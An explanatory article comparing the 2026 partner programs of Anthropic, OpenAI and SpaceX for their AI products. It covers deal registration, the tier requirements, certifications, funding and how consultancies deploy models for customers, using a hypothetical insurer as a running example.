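# SpaceX's Grok partner network compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 partner programs

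## How AI companies sell through partners

A partner program, or channel program, is a vendor's formal scheme for outside firms that sell, deploy or extend its product. The vendor sets entry requirements, trains the firms' staff, gives the firms money and technical help, and ranks them. The firms bring the product to organisations that the vendor would otherwise reach slowly or not at all. Makers of networking equipment and business software have run such programs for decades. In 2026, three developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models) started their own: Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for ChatGPT and its other products, and the rocket company SpaceX for Grok.

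People in the industry call these outside firms collectively "the channel". Systems integrators connect a product to a customer's existing systems and get it working. Strategy consultancies such as Bain or McKinsey advise executives on where a technology is worth using and how to reorganise work around it. Managed service providers (MSPs) run part of a customer's technology on an ongoing basis for a fee. Independent software vendors (ISVs) join a program so that their own products work with the AI company's. "Solution provider" is a loose term for a firm that resells, installs or manages technology for customers, and a very large one like Accenture does several of these jobs. Officially, firms don't have to be a certain size to join. Colleen Kapase, who leads OpenAI's program, told the trade magazine CRN in *OpenAI’s New Partner Network* that AI specialists with 100 to 150 employees had as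 much of a place in it as the giants.

### One sale from first contact to daily use

Partners look for customers that have bought access to a model but have not yet put it to use. A regional insurer, for example, might pay for a year of licences so that a language model can read incoming claims files and draft a first assessment of each. A trial on two hundred old claims goes well, but the project stalls because nobody has connected the model to the claims database or decided who answers for a wrong assessment. Sugue (2026), in *Anthropic names Gorilla Logic as Claude services partner*, reported that Gorilla Logic, an engineering firm, would concentrate on companies that have access to Claude but have not yet built it into the systems they use to run their business.

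The systems integrator that built the insurer's claims database sends staff to visit every month. On one visit, the head of claims complains about the stalled trial, and the integrator sees a possible project.

The integrator first registers the deal by entering the insurer's name and a project outline in the vendor's online portal. Prakash describes the usual sequence in *Deal Registration Program Rewards Lead to Happy Partners*. The vendor checks the lead against fixed criteria and accepts or rejects it. If the vendor accepts it, neither other resellers nor the vendor's own salespeople may compete for it for a set period, and the protection lapses if the partner fails to close the deal in time. Deal registration is therefore also commonly called deal protection. Without such a rule, the integrator would do best to keep the insurer's name to itself, since finding a customer costs much more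 than poaching one. Many vendors add a financial reward. *Registering for Protection*, an older Channel Insider commentary, mentions extra margin for the reseller that registers the deal.

Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) separates referral credit, a reward for sending the vendor new business, from a partner's rank. A firm can rise in rank by getting customers running on Claude and earn referral credit separately for bringing in new ones.

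The vendor and integrator now pursue the insurer together, which is called co-selling. The vendor's account executive explains the contract, one of its engineers answers questions about what the model can do with a forty-page medical report, and the integrator explains what the claims database will allow. Anthropic promised such help from the start. According to CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push*, its engineers would join partners on live customer deals and its technical architects would help scope the harder projects. Kapase, who puts "selling" in quotation marks, said in CRN's *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead* that the partner and vendor work out with the customer what it should change and how.

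The vendor may also give partners market development funds, which is money for marketing and winning customers. These funds might pay for a seminar where the integrator shows insurers a working demonstration. Kapase told CRN that OpenAI's $150 million budget covers such funds, as well as training and some of the cost of delivering projects.

The insurer signs two contracts. Suppose it spends $300,000 a year on model usage and a one-time $700,000 on integration (both figures are hypothetical). The $300,000 goes to the model's developer, or to a cloud provider if the insurer prefers to use the model through an existing account. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network* page lists Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft as places to get Claude. The $700,000 goes to the integrator, and the developer gets no share of it. A referral credit worth a tenth of the first year's usage would add $30,000 to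 the integrator's revenue, but the project fee is its main reason for doing the work.

Under a resale arrangement, the insurer would instead receive one bill. The integrator would buy usage from the developer at a discount, charge the insurer the full price and keep the difference. Some AI vendors offer partner discounts. For example, the security startup 7AI has a new two-tier program that combines them with deal registration (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest AI Channel Moves Of 2026*). Paid work around the model seems to matter more in the large developers' programs. Scott Blahauvietz of Ahead, a Chicago solution provider, described SpaceX's program as "a services partnership at this point" (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*). His firm would combine SpaceX's coding assistant with a cloud provider's model, then add its own consulting and, for some customers, managed services.

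The integrator's engineers then connect the model to the database, restrict which files it can open, take the design through the insurer's security review, and compare the model's drafts with the decisions of experienced adjusters. The ISV that makes the insurer's document-storage software has already built a plug-in that lets the model search the archive, and it collects its usual licence fee from the insurer. Somebody also has to retrain the adjusters. After four months, the model drafts assessments every working day. The trade calls this a production deployment, meaning a system in daily use rather than a trial. An MSP, possibly the same integrator under another contract, monitors the system for errors from then on.

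The finished system also helps the integrator's standing with the vendor. Vendors rank partners in tiers based on set requirements, and each tier brings benefits such as marketing money or cheaper exams. Production deployments usually count toward a tier, as do certifications, which individuals earn by passing a vendor's exam. An integrator can no longer count a certification once the person who holds it leaves. Select, the lowest of the three tiers in Anthropic's services track, requires ten certified people, two customers in production and one published customer story. Some vendors also award specializations, which recognize a firm's expertise in a single product or field, such as cybersecurity.

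### Why the developers wanted such firms in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave stalled AI trials as the main reason for their partner programs. Anthropic wrote in June that a successful pilot is different from a system a business can run on, and that the real work is in integration, evaluation and changes to people's jobs. OpenAI (2026) went further eleven days later and asserted that model capability no longer limited the value large organisations got from AI.

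Both companies sell models, so their view that the models aren't to blame deserves some suspicion, but people with no model to sell report much the same obstacles. Channel Dive, a trade news site, listed disordered data, inadequate infrastructure and gaps in governance, and described the return on AI spending as still elusive. Kelly Yeh, president of a small Virginia solution provider, told Kovar that every client asks above all how to keep proprietary data from leaking.

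EPAM Systems, a software engineering firm and Anthropic partner, offers a rough measure of the gap between starting AI projects and running them at scale. In CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*, an EPAM executive said that more than 80 percent of its 1,500-odd clients (more than 1,200) had at least one AI project, and that a little over 650 AI programs were running at scale. Even if each of those programs belonged to a different client, about half of the clients with a project would have none at scale. EPAM makes money by closing this gap and uses its own definition of "at scale", so the figure is only indicative.

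Closing it takes people, but how short of staff the developers were is harder to establish. Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of partnerships, spoke of "a small company" in his March interview with CRN, but he was praising Claude's effect on productivity and gave no headcount. The growth in demand is better evidence. Anthropic said the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year on Claude had risen sevenfold in a year, and more than 500 were spending at a rate above $1 million a year. If each of those 500 wanted two engineers on site for six months, they alone would need 500 engineer-years of work. Accenture alone had committed to training 30,000 of its professionals on Claude.

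In August, Corfield told Millward (2026), in *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Claude Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*, that the trained workforce companies need "barely exists today" and would have to number in the millions. At OpenAI, Kapase said deployment was probably the company's biggest need. She wanted partners to supply forward-deployed engineers, who build and launch systems inside a customer's organisation, and she wanted them to operate as an extension of OpenAI's own team.

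The developers could not have gained the consultancies' existing customers by hiring. The insurer in the example had worked with its integrator for years and knew the model's developer only by name, from the licence. OpenAI said it wanted partners with customer relationships, industry expertise and the capacity to deliver projects worldwide. Anthropic was forming alliances with such firms before it had a partner program. According to Channel Dive, it allied with Cognizant and Deloitte in 2025, Accenture that December and Infosys in February 2026.

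Many of these firms use the products themselves first. Cognizant gave about 350,000 of its employees access to Claude and then began using it in modernisation projects for customers. The research firm Omdia, a sister company of Channel Dive, found that two-thirds of the largest channel firms were piloting agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in 2025. Using the products internally also helps these firms sell them. Customers increasingly want partners that can show clear returns and proven cases, Corfield said in *Anthropic's Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption* (Millward, 2026).

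Partners join these programs for their own business reasons, not out of loyalty to one developer. Omdia estimated that AI services could be worth $267 billion to channel firms by 2030. Yeh, whose firm mostly sells Microsoft products, told Kovar that he has to pursue all of these technologies until the winners emerge. A developer that sells through partners therefore shares its customers with advisers who may later recommend a competitor.

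In a direct sale to an insurer, the developer's own salespeople find the customer and negotiate the deal, and its own engineers help build the system. The developer keeps the full price and learns directly what breaks, while the insurer deals with one company and can talk to people with inside knowledge of the model. However, each additional large customer requires more staff. At the opposite extreme, *What is Channel Sales?* (Bookstaber, 2024) asks readers to imagine a buyer for whom a consultant picks the software, a reseller sells it, and an outside support firm handles the renewal, without the maker ever selling directly. The developers have kept both options, so a partner can compete with its vendor's own engineers.

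### The three companies and the dates of their programs

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its partners work with the Claude models and Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software on instruction. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and its revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, CRN reported.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, by far the best-known consumer product from the three companies. Kapase said in June that OpenAI's technology had 900 million weekly users. Partners also work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which she said had grown from 2 million to 5 million users.

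SpaceX entered the field through acquisitions. It announced the purchase of xAI, Elon Musk's AI startup and the maker of Grok, on 2 February 2026, according to Berg (2026) in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*. That summer it acquired the coding startup Cursor for $60 billion in stock. Its AI business took the name SpaceXSI after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Constantin (2026) reported the change in early October in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*. Partners handle Grok and the coding tool, which the company still sold as Cursor on 12 October, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). By early December SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026).

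The three programs appeared over a little more than seven months of 2026:

- 12 March: Anthropic launches the Claude Partner Network and commits $100 million to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* (2026).
- 3 June: Anthropic adds the Services Track, a set of tiers for firms that deploy Claude, and the Partner Hub, a portal where partners check their standing and customers look for a firm.
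- 14 June: OpenAI announces the OpenAI Partner Network at its first partner summit, in San Francisco, with $150 million in initial funding. Channel Dive described it as a program for resellers, independent software developers and consulting firms.
- 15 July: OpenAI's program opens, as reported in CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know*.
- 22 October: SpaceX announces its program for Grok in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), after an early-access phase with more than 130 companies.

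## Anthropic's Claude Partner Network

Anthropic announced the Claude Partner Network at its first partner summit, a two-day meeting in Carlsbad, California, that ended on 12 March 2026. The company already had separate alliances with several large consultancies. The network put those firms on common terms and let any other firm apply for free.

Steve Corfield, head of business development and partnerships, runs the network. Anthropic hired him in November 2025 from Salesforce, the business-software company, where he had spent nearly eleven years, the last three in charge of alliances and channels. The colleagues CRN listed at the launch had also worked at conventional software companies. Phil Samenuk, who became head of partnerships in February, had spent about 15 years at Salesforce, and Michelle Tan, head of partner success, had run the partner program at Asana. Karl Kadon, global head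 of partner experience, arrived in March from the data company Databricks. The program they built has the parts of a conventional channel: ranks, exams, deal registration and marketing money. In August, Corfield described to Millward taking the pillars of a standard program and working out what each should mean for AI.

### What the $100 million pays for

Corfield promised the $100 million for "this year" (2026) in a launch statement that appeared in Northeast Herald's *Anthropic launches $100M Claude Partner Network to accelerate enterprise AI adoption*. Anthropic later called it an initial commitment. According to CRN, "a significant portion" would go directly to partners for training, sales preparation, marketing and help with customers' deployments.

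Some of the rest presumably pays for Anthropic's own technical support. The company planned to make its partner-facing team five times as large but didn't give the starting size, so outsiders can't calculate the planned headcount. It also promised local help with selling in foreign markets. Partners got the sales playbooks that Anthropic's own salespeople use and a starter kit for modernising old code, which Anthropic says is among the jobs large companies request most.

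By August, Corfield was more specific, telling Millward that the money was going into proofs of concept, first working versions of customers' systems, and a "customer investment fund". In the earlier insurer example, such a fund might cover part of the integrator's bill for the trial on two hundred old claims. Anthropic would earn its return later, if the trial became a system that used Claude every working day.

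In October, Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public showed that fees to channel partners had risen by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. This increase is not a measure of program spending, since the partner network's whole budget for the year is less than 4 percent of it. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) treated the increase as money spent on the channel.

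Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* offers a more likely explanation. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and records the cloud provider's cut as a sales and marketing cost. Most of the $2.7 billion is therefore probably the cloud providers' cut. Haranas cautioned that Anthropic's sales and marketing total excludes its spending on cloud providers, but his figures for that spending cover the computing power Anthropic buys from them, which is separate from their cut of sales.

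### The dispute with the Pentagon

On 4 March, eight days before the launch, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over exceptions Anthropic wanted to the military's use of Claude. The label stops companies from using Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and in the week of the summit it was asking a federal appeals court for an emergency stay.

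The timing was probably a coincidence, although The Next Web interpreted it as defiance. A two-day summit and a new professional exam take longer than eight days to prepare, and Corfield had been building his team since the winter.

Partners needed to know which work the label covered. A defence contractor such as Leidos, already a Claude partner, would have to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work but could still use it for other customers. Corfield told CRN that the label did not affect most customers worldwide and that partners were "still showing up". Microsoft, Google and Amazon publicly supported their customers' continued use of Claude. Corfield was speaking at his own launch event, where he would be expected to reassure partners, but the growth in the following months suggests he was right about commercial customers.

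Anthropic also kept selling to other parts of the government. On 27 October it announced an agreement to give the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, a 40 percent discount on Claude, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships* page. The agreement doesn't by itself resolve any open issues with the Pentagon.

### The Services Track

By early June more than 40,000 firms had applied to join. A list of that length is little help to a company looking for someone to build its claims system, so on 3 June Anthropic introduced the Services Track, which ranks firms that deploy Claude in three tiers. Anthropic set these minimum requirements:

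| Tier | Active certified people | Customers in production | Public customer stories | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 in the past 12 months | 1 | None |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 | None |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across three or more regions | 15 | Joint business plan with named executive sponsors |

A firm must meet every requirement in its row. New applicants start at an entry level called Registered, which is below Select, and commit to getting at least ten people certified.

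CRN reported the same tiers in June under the names Elite, Premier and Select, with Registered below them. Premier is the second-highest rank in that version, whereas Anthropic's Global Premier is the highest. Anthropic used its own names again in July, as did Corfield in August, so CRN may have worked from an earlier draft. Select was still in use in the autumn. *Making Sense joins Anthropic's Claude partner network* (Sugue, 2026) reported one new Select partner on 28 October, and the technology firm CloudKeeper announced the same rank in mid-November in *CloudKeeper Achieves Select Partner Tier in the Claude Partner Network Services Track* (2026).

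A certified person counts as active only if the certification is current and the person has used Claude in the past 90 days. A consultant who passes the exam in April and then spends the summer on a project without Claude drops out of the firm's total, and presumably returns to it after using Claude again. The rule means a firm can't maintain its total just by putting people through the exam.

Customers in production are those the firm has taken live with Claude. At Select, only those from the past 12 months count. A public story requires a customer willing to endorse the work publicly, which can be harder to get than the work itself. A bank, for example, may let a consultancy rebuild its systems but refuse to appear in the consultancy's marketing.

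Partners track all this in the Claude Partner Hub. A firm sees the same numbers about itself that Anthropic sees, updated daily, along with the requirements for the next tier. It can also connect the Hub to Claude and ask how many of its consultants hold an active certification or check the status of a deal it registered. CRN also mentioned credits for test environments and a built-in assistant called PAM AI.

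A public directory lists each partner's tier, certified staff, deployments and references. Buyers can use it to compare partners within the same tier, since a firm with ten certified people and one with 99 can both be Select.

### A worked example

In September 2026, a hypothetical consultancy of 150 people has 12 certified staff who use Claude regularly and three customers who went live in the spring, one of whom has agreed to a published story. It meets all the requirements for Select with a little to spare.

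Anthropic verifies every firm's standing each quarter but processes promotions only on 1 January and 1 July, with an extra round on 1 October in 2026, the first year. The consultancy can therefore become a Select partner in October. If it had qualified on 2 October, it would have had to wait until January.

To reach Preferred, the firm needs 88 more certified people, 12 more customers in production and two more public stories. It would then have a hundred certified people, two-thirds of its staff. One of Anthropic's exams tests everyday use of Claude and is open to project leads and business staff. Anthropic counts any current certification toward the total, so the firm could fill much of the gap quickly with that exam, though perhaps only fifteen of the hundred would be able to build anything.

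Suppose instead that in November two of the twelve leave and a third goes 90 days without using Claude. The firm is now one person short of Select, but it keeps its rank for now because Anthropic moves a firm down only at the annual review on 31 December, and only after 90 days' notice and a chance to close the gap. Notice given in November would end after this year's review. Read literally, the rule would let the firm stay at Select until the end of 2027, unless one of the exceptions in Anthropic's Program Guide applies.

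This slowness suits the partners. A consultancy that prints its tier on every proposal doesn't want to lose it because three people resigned in one month. But the customer risks hiring a Select firm that has dropped below the Select minimum, and can look up the firm's current numbers in the directory to check.

### One standard for firms of every size

Anthropic wrote that an AI specialist with ten employees has to meet the same requirements as a worldwide consultancy. The rules list no separate requirements for small firms, but they don't give small firms the same chances.

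A ten-person firm can reach Select if all ten people are certified and active, but it falls short of the requirement if one of them takes a long leave. Preferred requires a hundred certified people. Anthropic says a smaller firm climbs "by growing its certified bench", which for this firm means hiring ninety more people. A five-person firm can't keep the commitment it makes at the Registered level. Deloitte, which is making Claude available to 470,000 people, could meet the Global Premier requirement by certifying about 0.2 percent of them.

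The deployment requirement also favours larger firms. If an integration like the insurer's takes three engineers four months, ten engineers working at full capacity could finish ten a year. They would fall short of the fifteen required for Preferred even without the certification requirement.

In August, Corfield described the tiers by size, telling Millward that Select was for smaller regional integrators and Preferred for medium-sized ones. Kadon had told CRN in June that reach, relationships and the ability to invest alongside Anthropic were factors in the difference between tiers, and that the difference wasn't necessarily proficiency.

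Ranking firms this way helps a multinational that wants Claude in forty countries, because it needs a partner with thousands of trained people and Global Premier identifies such firms. But a buyer who reads the tiers as a ranking of skill can be misled. An excellent ten-person firm can hold the same rank as a mediocre sixty-person one, and a mediocre firm of five thousand can rank above both.

The published minimums don't measure how well a finished system works, except through a customer's willingness to praise it. Kadon said he didn't want to reward inputs or "bean counting", yet the number of certified people is an input. He and Corfield seem to know that the measures are incomplete. Corfield talked in August about adding a customer success score and some assessment of deployment quality. Kadon was designing a payment, due later in 2026, for deployments that materially improve a customer's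 results. Anthropic also said it would add specializations in particular industries and uses, which may help small expert firms more than the tiers can.

### Referrals and the contract

Referral credit doesn't count toward a partner's tier, so the integrator that brings in the insurer as a new customer stays in the same tier until the claims system goes live.

If referrals did count, a buyer looking at the directory couldn't tell a firm that builds well from one that sells well. Counting referrals would also disadvantage firms that specialise in rescuing stalled projects. These firms' customers already pay for Claude, so there is no new sale to refer, but Anthropic says it wants partners to do this work. Anthropic noted that such firms can qualify for a tier early.

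The separation is only partial. Every customer in production pays for usage, so a firm can't move up a tier without increasing Anthropic's revenue. Moving up also has commercial rewards. Tiered partners pay less for their first attempt at an exam, and Anthropic has assigned applied AI staff to work with teams at some Global Premier firms. The head of Caylent, a solution provider that went from about 100 certifications to more than 1,300 during 2026, told Haranas that Anthropic was introducing the company to more customers than before.

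Anthropic described the program in June as "predictable enough to plan around", but the *Claude Partner Network Agreement* lets the company change or end any part of it at any time. New terms take effect as soon as Anthropic posts them in the Hub, and a partner that objects can leave. Anthropic also decides at its sole discretion whether to admit a firm and at which tier, and it guarantees no benefits. The Program Guide overrides the agreement where the two conflict, which gives the published rules some weight, but Anthropic can rewrite the guide in the same way. Large vendors often write their standard contracts like this, and Anthropic would annoy thousands of firms by abandoning its own calendar. Still, the contract gives partners little to enforce, so a consultancy that hires ninety people to reach Preferred is relying on Anthropic's interest in keeping partners happy.

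Several other clauses affect how partners do business:

- Membership gives no right to resell Claude. A firm that wants to bill the insurer for usage needs a separate agreement.
- Partners are free to join competing programs, and Anthropic promises them no leads or revenue.
- Anthropic may inspect a partner's relevant records during membership and for a year afterwards. It can expel a firm immediately for wilfully misstating its tier.
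- A partner that uses Anthropic's funding or other benefits on a project for a government body must first tell that body in writing, and the benefits should not influence its advice.

The agreement has no matching disclosure rule for private customers, only a general ban on deceptive conduct, although the conflict of interest is the same. An integrator advising the insurer on which model to buy may earn referral credit from one of the vendors, so the insurer has good reason to ask about it.

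### Certifications

At the launch Anthropic offered one exam, Claude Certified Architect: Foundations, for people who design systems built on Claude. It promised others for sellers, architects and developers later in the year. Three more arrived at a partner event on 8 July, according to Hightower (2026), and Anthropic changed the price of the first one at the same time. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (2026) describes the full set:

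- Claude Certified Associate: Foundations tests everyday use, for anyone on a Claude project.
- Claude Certified Developer: Foundations is for engineers who build applications and agents.
- Claude Certified Architect: Foundations is the original exam, for people who design agent systems.
- Claude Certified Architect: Professional is the advanced one and covers integration, governance and evaluation in large companies.

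None of the four is specifically for salespeople, though they could take the Associate exam. Corfield told Millward in August that a professional-level exam for developers would follow by the fourth quarter and that training on Claude Security was being prepared.

Candidates must prove their identity before sitting the exams, which are supervised and administered by Pearson, the education company. These precautions are worth the expense because the results decide which tier a firm can reach, and a firm that needs its hundredth certified person has an incentive to have a colleague sit the test for someone else. Corfield said in *Anthropic's Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers* (Millward, 2026) that Anthropic was making the exams hard and tricky to pass, but a pass rate would be needed to confirm that.

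Customers may not care about certifications. Geoffroy Pajot, who runs AI partnerships at Capgemini, said in the same article that his clients wanted people who had solved real problems first-hand, and weren't asking about certification counts or training volume. Capgemini had itself pledged to certify 20,000 of its staff, so Pajot was probably not opposed to the program.

### Growth from June to October

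Anthropic has published its figures in different units, so they are easy to mix up. One person can hold several certifications, and a firm can register without any certified staff.

| Date in 2026 | Certified people | Certifications issued | Firms with certified staff | Firms in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 10,000 | | | 40,000 applied |
| 23 July | 36,000 | | 1,300 | |
| 31 August | about 75,000 | about 85,000 | nearly 2,000 | about 42,000 registered |
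| 30 September | over 150,000 | | over 4,000 | |
| 2 October | | over 175,000 | | 46,000, probably registered |

The September figures deserve the most trust because they come from the stock-market filing, as Haranas reported, and a company can face lawsuits over false statements in one. For the last row, Millward wrote on 2 October that professionals across 46,000 companies held the 175,000 certifications. That would be fewer than four per company, and more than ten times as many companies as the filing gave for two days earlier. The 46,000 is very probably the number of registered firms, which had stood at 42,000 a month before.

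On that reading, fewer than one in ten registered firms had any certified staff. Most of the firms in the headline partner count had only filled in a form. At most about 4,000 firms could have qualified for any tier at the October review, and in practice fewer, because Select requires ten active people and two live customers.

The number of certified people doubled in September alone, most likely because firms that missed the 1 October promotion round had to wait until January. In July, when the whole network had 36,000 certified people, Anthropic listed pledges from ten of the biggest partners that add up to 200,000 certifications or certified staff. Much of the later growth may therefore have come from a few consultancies working toward their own targets. Individuals also wanted certification, at least in India. Corfield told Millward that an event in Bengaluru meant to certify 5,000 people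 had a waiting list of 29,000.

These totals include everyone who has earned a certification, whether or not they had used Claude in the past 90 days. The tiers depend on the number of active practitioners, which is lower by an unknown amount. More than 400,000 people had completed Anthropic's partner training by July, about eleven for every certified consultant.

In June, Kadon expected the October round to promote hundreds of firms, perhaps thousands. The public evidence of that round is scattered announcements. Sugue reported Gorilla Logic's Select rank on 21 October, a week before Making Sense's, and in November the staffing and engineering firm Andela followed with *Andela is Named a Select Tier Services Partner* (2026). These announcements show that the tiers were operating, but not how many firms moved up.

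### Training engineers to work inside companies

An exam can test whether someone knows how to connect Claude to a database, but it can't easily test whether they can get a reluctant claims department to use the result. On 2 October, Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) announced a longer form of training, with a goal of 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. Anthropic calls them Frontier Deployed Engineers, a variation on the industry term "forward-deployed".

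*Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026) describes a training program in which employers nominate senior software engineers who each have a specific Claude project to lead at work. The engineers spend three days on simulated deployments with Anthropic staff and instructors, and take a graded practical on the fourth day. They then work on their real projects for twelve weeks, with support from Anthropic's engineers, before a final assessment. Those who pass earn a badge, and Anthropic expects to award the first in early 2027. The early groups meet in San Francisco, New York and London.

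The training is open to Anthropic's customers as well as its partners, so an insurer, for example, could send its own engineer and rely less on an integrator. Small consultancies are also eligible, though sending a senior engineer would disrupt a ten-person firm far more than it would Accenture.

The academy's $100 million, committed in October, pays for training that runs through 2027, which works out to $10,000 for each planned engineer. It is unclear whether any of it comes out of the $100 million committed to the partner network in March, which covers partner support in 2026.

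The target of 10,000 engineers is ambitious. Only five back-to-back twelve-week rounds fit between the announcement and the end of 2027, so each would need about 2,000 engineers, unless Anthropic runs overlapping groups or counts people after the first four days. For comparison, by October 2026 about 4,000 people had completed Basecamp, an existing Anthropic course based on the training its applied AI staff receive.

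### Software vendors

The tiers, the deployment counts and most of the exams are for service firms. ChannelLife's *Anthropic commits USD $100m to Claude partner push* (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic also wanted companies that build products on Claude. On its program page, Anthropic offers these companies a separate "Powered by Claude" directory. It also lists connectors, which let Claude work with outside databases and applications through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The maker of the insurer's document-storage software could seek a place in the directory and build a connector for its archive, but the June announcement included no tiers for companies of this kind.

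## OpenAI's Partner Network and the executives who run it

Like Anthropic's program, OpenAI's has ranks, training, co-selling and money for partners, but OpenAI has published much less about its rules. A small group of founding partners, most of them large consultancies, joined when OpenAI announced the program on 14 June 2026. Other firms could apply from 15 July.

Firms apply to join OpenAI's Partner Network, and OpenAI chooses which to accept. On its program page, it asks them to describe their capabilities, technical expertise and customer experience "to be considered". Those it accepts get training and support, then start working with OpenAI on customers. Colleen Kapase, who leads the program, was looking for firms that already had AI systems in production, CRN reported in July. When CRN asked her in June how many partners she wanted by the end of the year, she gave no number and said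 quality mattered more than quantity.

### Three tiers without published numbers

The tiers are Select, Advanced and Elite, from lowest to highest. OpenAI judges firms on sales performance, technical capability, co-selling with OpenAI and deployment experience, and promises a "high bar" at every tier.

OpenAI has not published the number of trained people, joint sales or live systems that any tier requires, either in its June announcement or on the program page, though partners may be able to read the requirements after enrolling. Kapase told Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges*, that the requirements were probably the highest she had ever seen. In July, an executive at a Google Cloud partner told Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Google Cloud Partner Director To ‘Shape And Scale’ Global Ecosystem*, that his firm was still finding out what OpenAI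 would need from it.

The hypothetical consultancy of 150 people can work out from Anthropic's rules that it needs 88 more certified staff to reach Preferred, but it can't make the same calculation for OpenAI's Advanced tier before applying. Similarly, the insurer comparing bids can see that a firm is Advanced but not what the firm did to qualify. This arrangement lets OpenAI raise a requirement without a public argument, or give a small firm credit for one unusually difficult deployment.

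Kapase also said partners were "blowing through" the requirements. That is hard to reconcile with the requirements being the highest she has seen, unless many firms already had most of the experience they needed. Eliza, a New York consultancy, probably did. *Going 'All In' On OpenAI* (Haranas, 2026) reports that OpenAI made Eliza an Advanced partner, the middle rank, in July, the month the program opened. Yet Eliza's chief executive, Stephen Garden, says the firm had none of OpenAI's badges, the credentials individuals earn, when the program launched. Either its staff earned many badges within weeks or OpenAI awarded the rank mostly for earlier work.

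Less prominent firms have joined at the lowest tier, Select. One is Enlighten Designs, a software company in Hamilton, New Zealand, that has been in business since 1998 and whose clients include energy companies, schools and local government (Sugue, October 2026, *Enlighten Designs named OpenAI Select Partner in NZ*). OpenAI has not disclosed how many partners are in each tier.

### Specializations and competencies

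In June, Kapase named four specializations to CRN: Codex, cybersecurity, agents and the API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. She said OpenAI needed them because its product was developing in many directions at once.

A firm has to earn a specialization before it can move up a tier. Kapase called this the first criterion, CRN reported. A generalist consultancy therefore has to choose a field, however many customers it brings in.

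Cybersecurity shows why a partner's field matters. A model can scan a company's code in an afternoon and list several hundred weaknesses. Kapase told Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Channel Chief*, that the real work starts after the scan. Somebody has to decide which weaknesses are dangerous and repair them without breaking the software, and an expert in office assistants may not be able to do that.

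In November OpenAI added 18 competencies, four for product areas and 14 for industries. Kapase told Haranas that they let partners declare what they know and where they want to specialize. She added that OpenAI looks at where it is selling and deploying with each partner, so a competency seems to depend on a firm's record as well as its own declaration. OpenAI has not published the criteria.

OpenAI also hasn't explained how the competencies relate to the specializations. The product areas Kapase mentioned in November were cybersecurity, agent building and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office tasks. Cybersecurity and agent building were already specializations in June. It is unclear whether a firm applying for a higher tier can use a competency in place of a specialization.

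The industry competencies may be the most useful part of the program for the insurer, because a firm can know Codex thoroughly without ever having worked on insurance claims. If insurance is among the 14 industries, the head of claims can start with firms that have done this work before, and an OpenAI account executive can do the same when choosing whom to bring to a meeting. Kapase said the competencies were meant to help OpenAI's salespeople as well as customers.

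### Training alongside OpenAI's engineers

OpenAI is also trying out a program called Forward Deployed Experts, in which partners' employees (the "experts") train with OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers. The two titles are easy to confuse because they have the same initials.

Kapase told CRN that OpenAI's forward-deployed staff lead the training at the company's headquarters, and that it is the highest level of partner training. Participants learn the methods OpenAI uses on its own projects, so they can start working with its engineers right away when a customer's system turns out to be harder than expected.

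Suppose the insurer's database rejects one in ten of the model's draft assessments, and the integrator can't tell whether the cause is its connection to the database or its instructions to the model. An engineer who has trained at OpenAI may recognise the problem, or at least know whom to call. OpenAI then has a customer with a working system and doesn't have to send one of its own employees for a month. OpenAI also has a services business that sends employees to other customers, and partners may have to bid against it.

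Reports differ on who can take part. OpenAI described a pilot with founding partners, but CRN reported three days later that only Elite partners were eligible. In November, Eliza's engineers attended a forward-deployed engineering boot camp with OpenAI, when Haranas still described the firm as an Advanced partner. Channel Dive had listed Eliza as a founding partner in June, so OpenAI's description fits better if the boot camp was part of the pilot. OpenAI has not said how many people it has trained this way.

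### What the $150 million buys

By November, Kapase was more specific about the uses of the $150 million than she had been in June. She told Haranas that OpenAI was helping to pay for proofs of concept, hackathons, and work after a sale. OpenAI supports hackathons, short events where people build rough working versions of an idea, at both customers' offices and partner firms.

The money for work after the sale addresses a mistaken assumption Kapase described in her other November interview, that ChatGPT Work will function once a company has bought the subscription. In her experience, someone has to train the users, connect the product to the right applications and help people change how they work. Customers often haven't budgeted for this work.

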